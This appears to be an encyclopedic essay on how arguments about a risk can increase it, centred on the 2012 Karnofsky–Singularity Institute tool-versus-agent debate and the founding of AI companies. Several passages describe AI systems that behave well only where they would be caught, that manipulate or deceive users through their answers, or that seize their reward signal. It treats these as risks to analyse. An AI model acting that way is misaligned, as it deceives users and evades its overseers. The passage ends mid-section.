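# When arguments for reducing a risk increase it, and how such effects are assessed

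## How a warning can raise the risk it describes

Charities, research institutes and campaigns that try to reduce a danger spend much of their effort arguing that a weapon, a disease or a new technology is serious enough to deserve money, attention or rules. People who make such arguments, called risk arguments here, usually hope that listeners will become more careful, and many do. But others start building the dangerous thing themselves, or hurry because they expect a rival to build it. This problem has come up with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ordinary public campaigns, and in recent years people have argued about it most in connection with artificial intelligence (AI).

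Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky helped to bring about two of the companies he fears. But Altman may have been wrong, and his post is weak evidence of why anyone founded a company, since the newsletter's writer read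 it as a retort to a critic.

A second-order effect of an action is one that comes about through other people's reactions to it. For example, any effect Yudkowsky's essays had on the pace of AI came through readers who founded, funded or joined companies. The sign of an argument is whether its net effect is to increase or decrease the risk. Working out the sign requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if nobody had made the argument. A backfire is a net increase in a risk that results from an effort to reduce it. A warning that inspires a reckless project has not backfired if it also inspires safety work that more than makes up for the added risk.

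### What a listener learns from "large", "near" and "neglected"

An organisation that works to reduce a danger has to explain why its cause deserves money more than others do. It tends to argue that the danger is large, near and neglected. When the danger comes from a technology, the same three claims can also make a case for starting a company to build it. An investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity learns that AI could be extremely powerful. If it is also near, he has reason to act soon, and if few people work on it, he may be able to take the lead cheaply.

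A warning can raise the risk it describes when the danger comes from something that people who hear the warning could want and could act to get. Most warnings, such as one about an asteroid that may strike the Earth, describe something nobody would want.

Leaving out the claim that a technology is powerful is not much of a solution, because the warning then loses its point. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed facing this choice as a writer in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes. He observed that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", and he had mixed feelings about telling people that AI could matter enormously and soon. But he thought that nobody could understand the risk, or do useful work on it, without first accepting something like that claim.

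### Six channels

A warning can raise a risk in at least six ways.

1. Listeners enter the dangerous activity. Someone who had never thought about AGI reads that it may arrive within his lifetime, and starts a company to build it.
2. Rivals speed up. A defence ministry hears that AI will decide future wars and enlarges its own programme, and the ministry of a neighbouring country notices and does the same.
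3. A malicious person gets the idea. An article on how easily an intruder could poison a reservoir will reach some readers who would like to poison one.
4. The recommended remedy is itself dangerous. A laboratory that grows a deadly pathogen in order to test a vaccine has created one more place from which the pathogen can escape.
5. Opponents mobilise. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was furious at the AI "doomer" movement in November 2023, as Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported, and anger like his raises the risk if it turns into money or votes against safety measures.
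6. People relax because someone seems to be handling the problem. A legislator learns that a well-funded institute studies AI safety, and moves on to another issue.

A warning can cause harm even when everyone understands it. The vaccine laboratory does what the warner advised, and the would-be poisoner has understood the article. A clearer explanation may keep some listeners from founding a company or joining a race, but it will not stop the poisoner and could make him more effective.

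People can also relax after years of concern. In a scenario Karnofsky described, AI systems misbehave in some alarming incidents, and the public worries. Developers then train the systems to stop, the incidents become rarer, and people conclude that the problem is solved. But the training has produced systems that behave well wherever someone would catch them, and cause trouble only where nobody would or where people could no longer stop them. Listeners who had learned only that AI "could be dangerous", and not how, would take the drop in incidents as good news. They would then feel free to go ahead at full speed, more confident than if they had never worried.

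### The friend who hears half the message

Karnofsky's main illustration on Cold Takes is a conversation between two friends. To get his friend to care about the risk from AI, the speaker needs to convey that AI could become very powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. He has to begin with the power of AI, because the friend has no reason to care about haste in building something unimportant. The claim about power is also easier to grasp, so the friend accepts it before he has taken in why haste is dangerous, and thinks he has understood the whole argument. He announces that the people and countries he likes must build AI first, and leaves to help them do it as fast as possible.

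A warning can raise the risk it describes even if everything the speaker says is true and nobody involved is foolish or malicious. This can happen when the warning makes two claims, and the second depends on the first but is harder to follow. Any audience will include people who take in only the first claim, which is worse than taking in both or neither. The number of people in each group matters less than what they can do. One listener with a large budget who took in only the first claim could have more effect than a roomful of people who took in both.

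Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant instances but should not give examples, so readers cannot check the cases. He worried most about people in and around governments, particularly in national security. In his view, officials there think a great deal about staying ahead of other countries and much less about dangers that threaten their own country only because they threaten every country. An official who thinks this way will find the friend's conclusion natural.

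The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, the view that what matters most is who builds powerful AI first, rather than the caution frame, the view that a rushed race could leave everyone worse off. Karnofsky had described both at greater length in an earlier Cold Takes essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* The worst outcome he considered there was misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims of their own and push humanity aside. The second worst was a world in which countries or coalitions with very advanced technology race or fight for control. Either outcome becomes more likely when developers rush. A person in the caution frame will want better relations between the great powers, less money flowing into AI research, and developers who think hard before they publish or scale up their work. A person in the competition frame focuses on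 which government or company will be making the decisions when the technology arrives, and may want to speed up whichever country or company they trust. Someone in the caution frame would see that as making things worse.

Karnofsky expected the competition frame to attract more people than it should, mostly for reasons to do with motivation. He thought people get more excited about helping the good side win than about avoiding a disaster that has no villain, and that they are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favourite company can also be both exciting and lucrative. Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to picture, while misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are guesses about psychology, and he offered no measurements to support them.

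However, he took both frames seriously and remained unsure which was more helpful. He also pointed out that a person can hold the caution frame and still be in a hurry, because a country that gets far enough ahead may be able to slow down and take care at the end. The story of the two friends leaves out this possibility. A listener could understand the whole message, including the part about haste, and still set out to build AI first.

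Whether that listener has raised the risk depends on how hard it is to avoid misaligned AI, and experts disagree about that. If it is very hard, a new competitor makes a catastrophe more likely. If it is easy, the main danger may be that the wrong people get powerful AI first, and a new competitor with good intentions could reduce that danger. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5 per cent, others put it above 95 per cent, and the rest were spread between. Two people can therefore agree on what a warning led its listeners to do and still disagree about whether it raised or lowered the risk.

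### Which messages, and how to send them

The story led Karnofsky to think that two kinds of message are risky without a serious effort to add the rest of the argument. The first is the general message that powerful AI matters enormously and may come soon, since many people respond by wanting to build it before others do. The second is the message that AI could be dangerous to the world, when the speaker does not explain how or dwells on the risks that are easiest to understand. Listeners still infer that AI is powerful, but because their picture of the danger is crude, they are more likely to dismiss it once the crude problems go away. Karnofsky also opposed shouting slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!", if only because listeners may come to associate an important idea with annoying people.

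He wanted people to hear first that a misaligned AI would threaten all humans, including those who built it. This addresses the friend's mistake, because being first is no advantage if the system threatens whoever builds it, so the listener has a reason to slow down and cooperate. He also wanted people to understand that evidence of safety can mislead, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it. He preferred long conversations with people who already trust the speaker to messages that go viral. He wanted listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which few people could do after hearing only a slogan.

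He had tried to follow similar rules. In a footnote he listed the precautions he took with an earlier series of essays, *The Most Important Century*, which argued that AI might transform the world within decades. He chose a title with a long time frame because he expected it to be less exciting to the sort of people who worried him. He raised misaligned AI in two pieces before he discussed how soon the technology might arrive, and he ended the series with a piece against rushing into action. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them, because he thought hosts who were already interested would treat the subject more carefully. He did not claim to have got every trade-off right, and he did not report checking whether any of these precautions worked.

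Karnofsky rejected the view that raising awareness of AI risk has so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI. He asked readers to imagine a world in which nobody had made the effort. That world might have more time left before dangerous AI arrives, but it would have almost no awareness of the risk and no community of people working on it, and he judged that worse on balance. His argument has the right form, since it compares the actual world with a counterfactual and acknowledges a downside. But the comparison is entirely imagined, and its result depends on how much good the community will eventually do, which he left for a later essay. He had also raised a related worry in 2012, as a critic of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. By 2023 his own foundation had helped fund much of the community whose value he was judging.

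### Information hazards

Karnofsky's friend does harm because he has understood too little, but learning something true can also lead listeners to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave this problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause it.

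Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, are the plainest examples of information that can increase a risk, but Bostrom thought that much less could be enough. A general idea is an "idea hazard" when a capable person can work out the rest. For example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. An "attention hazard" does not require a new idea. A person who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and finding the best takes work. When officials and experts concentrate their public discussion on defence against viruses, they make that search easier, even though every fact they mention may already be in print. An argument about a risk also draws attention to it, so it is almost inherently an attention hazard.

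Bostrom also explained how a country can damage its own security by learning too much. Suppose it is already far stronger than its enemies and invests heavily in new weapons to extend its lead. Its secrets leak, perhaps faster as the gap widens. If no country can keep more than about one generation of weapons to itself, each new generation soon reaches the enemy, the lead stays the same, and both sides end up with more destructive weapons. A warning that an enemy is catching up can lead a government to make this mistake.

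A warning can lead people to work on a dangerous technology, and that work can continue after the reason for the warning has gone. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom considered this fear reasonable given the information available when the project began, though it turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought that he had been right to join, but he blamed himself for not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose without one.

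Hiding an idea can also be risky, because an enemy who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example of a failed attempt is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom accepted that efforts to think about the largest risks might do more harm than good, though he said one likes to believe they do more good. He classified the ways in which information can cause harm, but did not try to estimate how often it does so or how the harm compares with the benefits. His categories help an investigator find possible harms in a particular case, but they do not show whether the overall effect is harmful or beneficial.

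### Prophecies that change the outcome

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but many risk arguments are forecasts, and nobody knows yet whether they are true. People can also hear a forecast about themselves and react to it. The sociologist Robert Merton noted that a rumour about a bank can affect the bank, whereas predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

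Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Some queue to withdraw their savings, which alarms others, and the bank fails. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, starts as a false belief and leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. His other examples include two nations whose leaders believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. A warning that countries will inevitably race to build AGI could work the same way if officials in those countries believe it.

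The sociologist Michael Biggs later turned the idea into a test in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011). For a prophecy to be self-fulfilling, someone must hold a belief about a person or thing, act on it, and by acting make it true. At least some of those involved must also mistake the order of events and think that the belief merely reflected the facts. The test is whether a different belief would have led to a different result. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, one can ask whether the crowd would have gone home had the police held back, even if it may be pointless to ask whether it was "really" violent beforehand.

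It is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning helped cause the outcome it predicted. A bank that fails after a warning, for example, may have been insolvent anyway. Merton remarked that the prophet will always point to what happened as proof that he was right from the start. If a writer warns of an AI race and one follows, the writer will say the forecast was good and critics will say the warning did damage, but the race alone cannot settle who is right. Biggs described three ways to study such effects. Researchers can manipulate beliefs in an experiment, as doctors do with placebos. They can examine a real episode in which the belief is now known to have been false, such as a fraudulent investment scheme. They can also follow many similar cases over time and compare them statistically. None of these methods works very well for the founding of a particular company, because it happened only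 once and cannot be repeated without the warning.

A forecast can also change people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. People who warn of a danger hope for this effect. The usual example is the Year 2000 problem. People feared that computers would break down when their clocks reached the new century, so they made large-scale repairs beforehand, and few serious failures followed. Because the predicted harm doesn't occur, a successful warning of this kind looks much like a false alarm afterwards.

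Backfire overlaps with self-fulfilling prophecy, but Merton's term covers only predictions that begin as false beliefs. A warning about a real danger can also backfire if people's reactions make the danger larger or bring it closer.

### Three questions for each case

The best evidence that a warning changed what people did is a record from the time, such as a letter or the minutes of a meeting, in which a decision-maker gives the warning as a reason. Later recollections are weaker evidence, because people make their motives look better in hindsight and sometimes hold grudges. Altman's post about Yudkowsky is one such recollection, written more than seven years after OpenAI's founding. It also matters whose behavior changed, since a warning that influenced thousands of readers but no one with money or authority may not have affected the risk.

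Judging a warning's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. A founder who cites a warning might have started the same company a little later for the profit or the scientific interest, and if he had not, someone else might have. The effect will often be that a project began earlier, for instance by three years. How much this matters depends on what people would have done with the extra time. If nobody would have used it to make the technology safer, losing it matters less than it seems to.

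An assessment also has to weigh any good the argument did against the harm. The essays that attracted a founder may also have attracted researchers who found a way to make his product safer, or officials who wrote rules for it. Karnofsky's defence of raising awareness depends entirely on such benefits. They are hard to compare with the harm, because the harm may consist of lost time and the benefits of trained people and better rules. Any numerical estimate has to assume how much of one offsets a given amount of the other.

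## The 2012 case against the Singularity Institute's arguments

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that following the Singularity Institute's advice would make AI more likely to destroy humanity, the disaster the charity worked to prevent. Yudkowsky's institute, a small Californian organisation founded in 2000, is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few of them to donors. GiveWell (2010) had already said on its blog that the Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for donors to do good, though the writer planned to learn more and was open to changing his mind. GiveWell concentrated on fields such as international aid, but its donors kept asking about the Institute. After it opened GiveWell Labs, a branch that could consider any kind of charity, it could no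 longer answer that the subject was outside its scope. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the Institute. He posted the essay on LessWrong, a website popular with the Institute's supporters, and said that his colleagues agreed with the verdict but that the arguments were his own.

### The Institute's case in six steps

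Karnofsky gave the Institute's reasoning in his own words, roughly as follows.

1. Someone may build an AGI within the next 20 to 100 years. Karnofsky used the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, which is a higher bar than most definitions set.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and it will act to make the score as high as it can.
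3. It will be so much more intelligent than people that it can reshape the world to raise its score, and nobody will be able to stop it.
4. Everything therefore depends on whether the utility function fits what people want. The Institute called an AGI "Friendly" if it does. An "Unfriendly" one would wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. The things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, so the AGI will be Unfriendly unless its designers take great care.
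6. Somebody must therefore work out a theory of Friendliness before the first powerful AGI arrives, and either build a Friendly AGI or give the theory to others who are building one.

People had long argued about whether AGI was near and whether it would be as powerful as the Institute thought. Karnofsky said he would have found the case strong if those had been the only doubts. His three objections were to parts of the argument that he thought the Institute had never defended.

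### A Friendly agent would probably go wrong

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute builds an AGI and writes what it believes is an airtight argument that its utility function is Friendly. The Institute has 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument, then switches the AGI on. Karnofsky put the chance of a result about as bad as an Unfriendly AGI at more than 90 per cent.

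Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He borrowed an example from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that their definition of security left something out. Karnofsky thought that an AGI could fail in more ways than a cipher. Its programmers might fail to write down the values they had in mind, or write them down correctly and find that the values themselves were catastrophic. Even with the right values, the AGI might be mistaken about the world, and the mistake might not show until the AGI had already made large changes.

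By the Institute's own account, even a small error in any of this would probably be fatal, so nobody could learn from it. In Karnofsky's experience, complicated plans usually fail when the planners get no feedback along the way.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best. The driver can reject the route or ask for another, and the program has no goal that misleading him would serve. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can choose which kind to build if they can separate the calculation from what follows, which Karnofsky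 thought was possible with nearly all existing software.

He distinguished tools from the "oracles" the Institute had discussed. As he read them, these were usually agents with their own goals that their makers had locked up and forced to answer questions. A tool would have no goals and would not need locking up. Researchers could also use a tool AGI to help make agents safe, by examining the behaviour a utility function would be likely to produce before giving that function to an agent.

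He had worked out much of this a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains notes from their call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one quite unlike what they imagined, and that the steps they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

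In the emails, Karnofsky sketched his "Google Maps AGI" as a few lines of code. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. Tallinn replied that such a program would be unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. His example was a master program that queries it for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected rival owners of such systems to be under great pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human and to have the machines improve their own code.

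Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But he agreed that a tool AGI would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its owner get whatever they wanted. He was more afraid of someone using it to take over the world than of someone connecting it to a careless program. He thought Friendliness theory would not reduce that danger, since a greedy owner would not use it and an owner with good intentions would not need it.

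Near the end of the exchange, Tallinn listed what he thought Karnofsky had to believe to dismiss the Institute's work. The first AGI would have to be a tool, its calculations would need to have no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability that all this was true below 10 per cent simply because it required so many things to be true, and probably below 1 per cent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but close enough. However, he thought it most likely that people working with specialised AI systems would make the Institute's work obsolete before anybody built an AGI.

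By 2012 Karnofsky had replies to the usual reasons for thinking that an AGI must be an agent. If the AGI comes from a program that rewrites its own code, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool rather than an agent. If the program needs more data, it can recommend collecting them. If people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals, he argued, they would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed and would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought security measures to stop such people would be more useful than a theory.

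### A scenario with too many parts

The third objection was that Friendliness theory would matter only if the future went one particular way. In the Institute's scenario, AI jumps from something like present-day software to a machine that outdoes people at everything, and the theory is ready when this happens. Karnofsky thought it more likely that specialised programs would improve steadily and change the world so much that nobody would need a theory that predated them. He had told Tallinn that some of the Institute's work was like designing Facebook before the internet, or even before the computer.

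He also doubted that developers would find intelligence and Friendliness separate problems. As far as he knew, the only way to judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was to see how helpful it was. A program that passes this test is already doing roughly what people want, so the ordinary work of making AI intelligent might also make it Friendly. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

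### What Karnofsky concluded

Karnofsky thought that an all-powerful agent would very likely cause a disaster even if its makers used the best theory available. He thought that tools were much safer, and that programmers normally built tools. The Institute was encouraging people to build agents. He concluded that if the Institute's work on Friendliness theory had any effect on the danger, it would "increase the risk of human extinction", though he thought it far more likely to have no effect. In his summary, he applied the same reasoning to the Institute's arguments, writing that they "would, if accepted, increase rather than decrease the risk" of a catastrophe.

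Both statements are conditional, so Karnofsky was not claiming that the Institute had made the world more dangerous. He estimated that its work would probably make no difference and had a small chance of doing harm.

The conclusion depends on what developers would have built without Friendliness theory, as well as on how dangerous Friendly agents are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent built without the theory has a 99 per cent chance of ending in disaster, an agent built with it 91 per cent, and a tool 20 per cent. If half of all developers would build agents anyway, and all of them use the theory, the average risk falls by 4 percentage points. But the risk rises by 71 points for each developer whom the theory persuades to build an agent instead of a tool. The theory then does more harm than good if it persuades more than about one in nine of the tool builders. If nine in ten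 developers would have built agents anyway, the theory lowers the average risk slightly even if it persuades all the rest.

On Karnofsky's view of the race for power, developers who would build agents anyway may be in too much of a hurry to use the theory. If so, the theory doesn't help them, and it does net harm if it persuades even one careful developer to build an agent instead of a tool.

Karnofsky's charge is different from Altman's claim that Yudkowsky got people interested in building AGI. The charge would be supported by a developer who planned to build a tool but built an agent because of the Institute's theory. An entrepreneur who founds an AGI company because of the Institute but ignores everything about Friendliness supports only Altman's claim. A historian would check companies' designs for evidence of Karnofsky's charge and records of how the companies began for evidence of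 Altman's claim.

### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky separately questioned the Institute's competence. He thought it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and that its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected this reasoning, and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

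However, he thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund reserved for such work until a better organisation appeared. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from the Institute.

### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director in November 2011, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and largely accepted its criticism of how the Institute had been run. He thought Karnofsky was mistaken on the other points, but that the Institute had never answered them in clear writing. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011, including a strategic plan, a donor database and regular checks on the bank accounts. He said later in the thread that much of this came straight from a *Dummies* book on running a non-profit.

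In a longer reply that July, Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AGI would be extremely hard to build, but he thought that failing to try was worse, because an Unfriendly one would then be almost certain. The 90 per cent figure therefore counted against the Institute only if there was a safer alternative, so Karnofsky's first objection depended on his second. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Karnofsky had not made the common mistake of thinking that everyone would be fine if people only built tools. He rejected that idea because he thought agents were powerful and people would want them. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

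Muehlhauser also thought that Karnofsky had made the Institute's case sound more specific than it was. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and will not necessarily do what people like, that research can improve the odds, and that it should start now because it may take a long time. This argument does not require a sudden jump in ability or a particular design. It answers the third objection well, but it defends a much broader programme than the one Karnofsky had attacked, since many kinds of research could improve the odds without any theory of Friendly utility functions.

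Yudkowsky (2012) answered the objection about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that Karnofsky had misunderstood what a specialist in Friendly AI does. In his view, a tool and an agent would be much alike inside, since both must model the world and work out what the user wants, and both need someone who can look at the mathematics and see what it would do in reality. He compared the claim that such a specialist is useful only for agents to supposing that an expert who predicts orange sales could not predict banana sales.

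He then explained why a tool might not stay safe. Karnofsky's program considers every possible action, but a real program can't do this for a hard problem. It has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. People needed years of mathematics and a cluster of computers to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves. A tool that could outperform people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, unlike one that only chooses a route on a map.

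Displaying the answer is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Scientists may be unable to check the prediction, so they have to trust it or give up the benefit. The designers could require the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but it would then choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from another commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The forecast was accurate, and the patient understood it. If the tool instead scores answers by how good the outcome is for the user, it may tell him something false because believing it would lead him to act well.

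Yudkowsky also disputed that tools are the normal kind of software. Computers rearrange their memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for a person's approval, and trading programs place orders much faster than a person could read them. He argued that people overestimate how much software communicates with them because that is the software they notice. He thought it unreasonable to blame the Institute for not discussing tools, because every critic had a favourite solution and hardly any had chosen this one. As for the 90 per cent, he asked how Karnofsky could know that so many intelligent people would miss something, and wrote that human values are complicated but not infinitely complicated.

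This last point shows that Karnofsky had little support for his number. But Yudkowsky did not show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. Karnofsky had called tools dangerous too, and claimed only that they were much safer than agents. A person has to accept a tool's misleading answer before it does harm, and may notice that something is wrong.

### Karnofsky's answer, and AIXI

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more exact proposal that used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes and picks the actions that should earn it the most reward. Yudkowsky had said that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward signal.

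Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute the policy AIXI would follow and print it in readable form, without carrying it out. The program would use a fixed procedure and have no utility function of its own. People would ask what effects the policy would have, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy themselves. After enough good results, they could let the machine do more. He thought this would work better than trying to settle the theory before there was any AGI to experiment on.

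Yudkowsky replied that the plan failed at its first step. AIXI's goals are about its own sensory data, such as the signal that represents reward. Its models of the world are programs that predict these data, and nobody can tell which part of such a program stands for a person or a tree, so its designers cannot give it a goal about the outside world. He said nobody could do this even for a very simple goal, such as making gliders, which are small moving patterns in the mathematical game Life. He also did not believe that a fixed procedure could explain an alien plan to people without considering how they would understand each possible statement.

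Yudkowsky's objection about goals is strong, but it applies to Friendly agents as well as tools. If nobody can give an AGI a goal in the outside world, nobody can build a Friendly agent either. Yudkowsky thought this was a reason to do the research first, but Karnofsky could just as fairly call it a reason to doubt that theory without experiments would solve the problem.

### Why tools turn into agents

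The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that economic pressure would turn tools into agents even if tools were safer. If a person has to approve every action, the system can act only as fast as that person. A company that drops this requirement can act faster and more cheaply than its competitors, who then have a reason to drop it too. Tallinn had made much the same argument about rival owners of tool AGIs.

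Branwen also argued that agents would be better at the thinking itself. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or when to use another program will learn more than one that must accept whatever its makers supply. Developers who only want better predictions therefore have a reason to let their system act, even if only inside a computer. This weakens Karnofsky's claim that calculation and action are separate steps, because a capable system may have to take many actions to calculate well.

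If Branwen was right, the Institute could hardly have steered the world away from tools, since developers were going to abandon them anyway. But economic pressure does not always remove people from decisions. The law can require a human signature, as it does for many medicines, and a company may keep a person in charge because it would have to pay for any accident.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

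By 2016 GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project, and Karnofsky wanted it to spend much more on AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the organization that year. He called it an outstanding opportunity for a donor because it was extremely important and highly neglected.

That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he had started to take the risk seriously. He had originally guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry about it and did not bother to argue with people who did. He had thought that the difference between tools and agents might well be one of those reasons. After he got to know researchers in the field, saw how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety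 in Puerto Rico, he came to believe that the experts did not have the strong reasons he had assumed. His change of mind about the risk did not imply that the Institute's approach to reducing it was right.

Karnofsky had kept in touch with the Institute in the meantime. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists meetings with it in 2013 and 2014 on its web page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt attended the October 2013 meeting. According to the notes, Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. A colleague named Paul was working on probabilistic metamathematics, a branch of mathematical logic.

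Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which builds and sells AI agents, in 2025. That job cannot explain his 2012 criticism of the Institute, but it now gives him a personal interest in whether warnings, or the companies founded in response to them, have done more good than harm.

### The agents of 2026

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it was close to what Karnofsky had meant by a tool. A person typed a question, read the program's reply and decided what to do with it. Within a few months, programmers were connecting such models to simple loops that gave the model a goal, carried out the command it wrote, reported the result and prompted it for the next command. These loops were almost exactly the "master" program that Tallinn had described in 2011, and they proved both easy and tempting to build. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that write and run software with little supervision.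 Karnofsky was right about what the first widely used general AI would look like, but people turned it into an agent sooner than he expected.

The Institute had expected agents, but it was wrong about how they would be built. Developers train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, rather than writing a utility function and proving that it is Friendly. They then train the network further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks where a program can check the result, and they find out how it behaves largely by testing it. This is much closer to the development by experiment that Karnofsky recommended than to the theory the Institute hoped to finish first. He had also suggested letting a system skip steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. Many programmers now do something similar, approving an agent's commands one at a time at first and later letting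 it run, though probably as much for convenience as because they have evidence that it is safe.

The companies do not seem to have built agents because of Friendliness theory. They had a good commercial reason to build them, since customers will pay more for finished work than for advice on how to do it. Their training methods also do not rely on the theory. So Karnofsky's condition, that the theory either raise or lower the risk, has probably not been met so far. His guess that the work would be irrelevant has held up better than his guess about tools.

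The Institute did have some influence through the people it worked with, however. Paul Christiano, the colleague in the 2013 notes, later worked at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training AI systems on human judgements. Companies used it to make chatbots more helpful and better behaved, which also made them easier to sell. The method did not come out of the Institute's work on probabilistic metamathematics, and Christiano might well have worked on AI safety without the Institute. But if his time there led him to AI safety, the Institute indirectly affected how developers train modern AI.

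## Risk arguments and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

In his 2023 post, Altman gave Yudkowsky part of the credit for both DeepMind and OpenAI, and joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. In *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres wrote that Altman was partly teasing but essentially right. The evidence for such claims is uneven. Letters, emails and blog posts from the time record some of the links between warnings and companies, and participants recalled others many years later. Critics have inferred the rest, mainly because the same few people appear repeatedly.

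### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years. Around 2000 Legg worked at Webmind, a start-up led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Re: ‘friendly AI’ research*, an email that seems to date from October 2000, Yudkowsky mentioned trading comments with Goertzel about Friendly AI on the SL4 mailing list. He hoped to convince Goertzel that an AI might very quickly become far more intelligent than people, or at least that its designers should prepare for this. Legg wrote on the same list, according to Torres, and later commented under Yudkowsky's articles on LessWrong.

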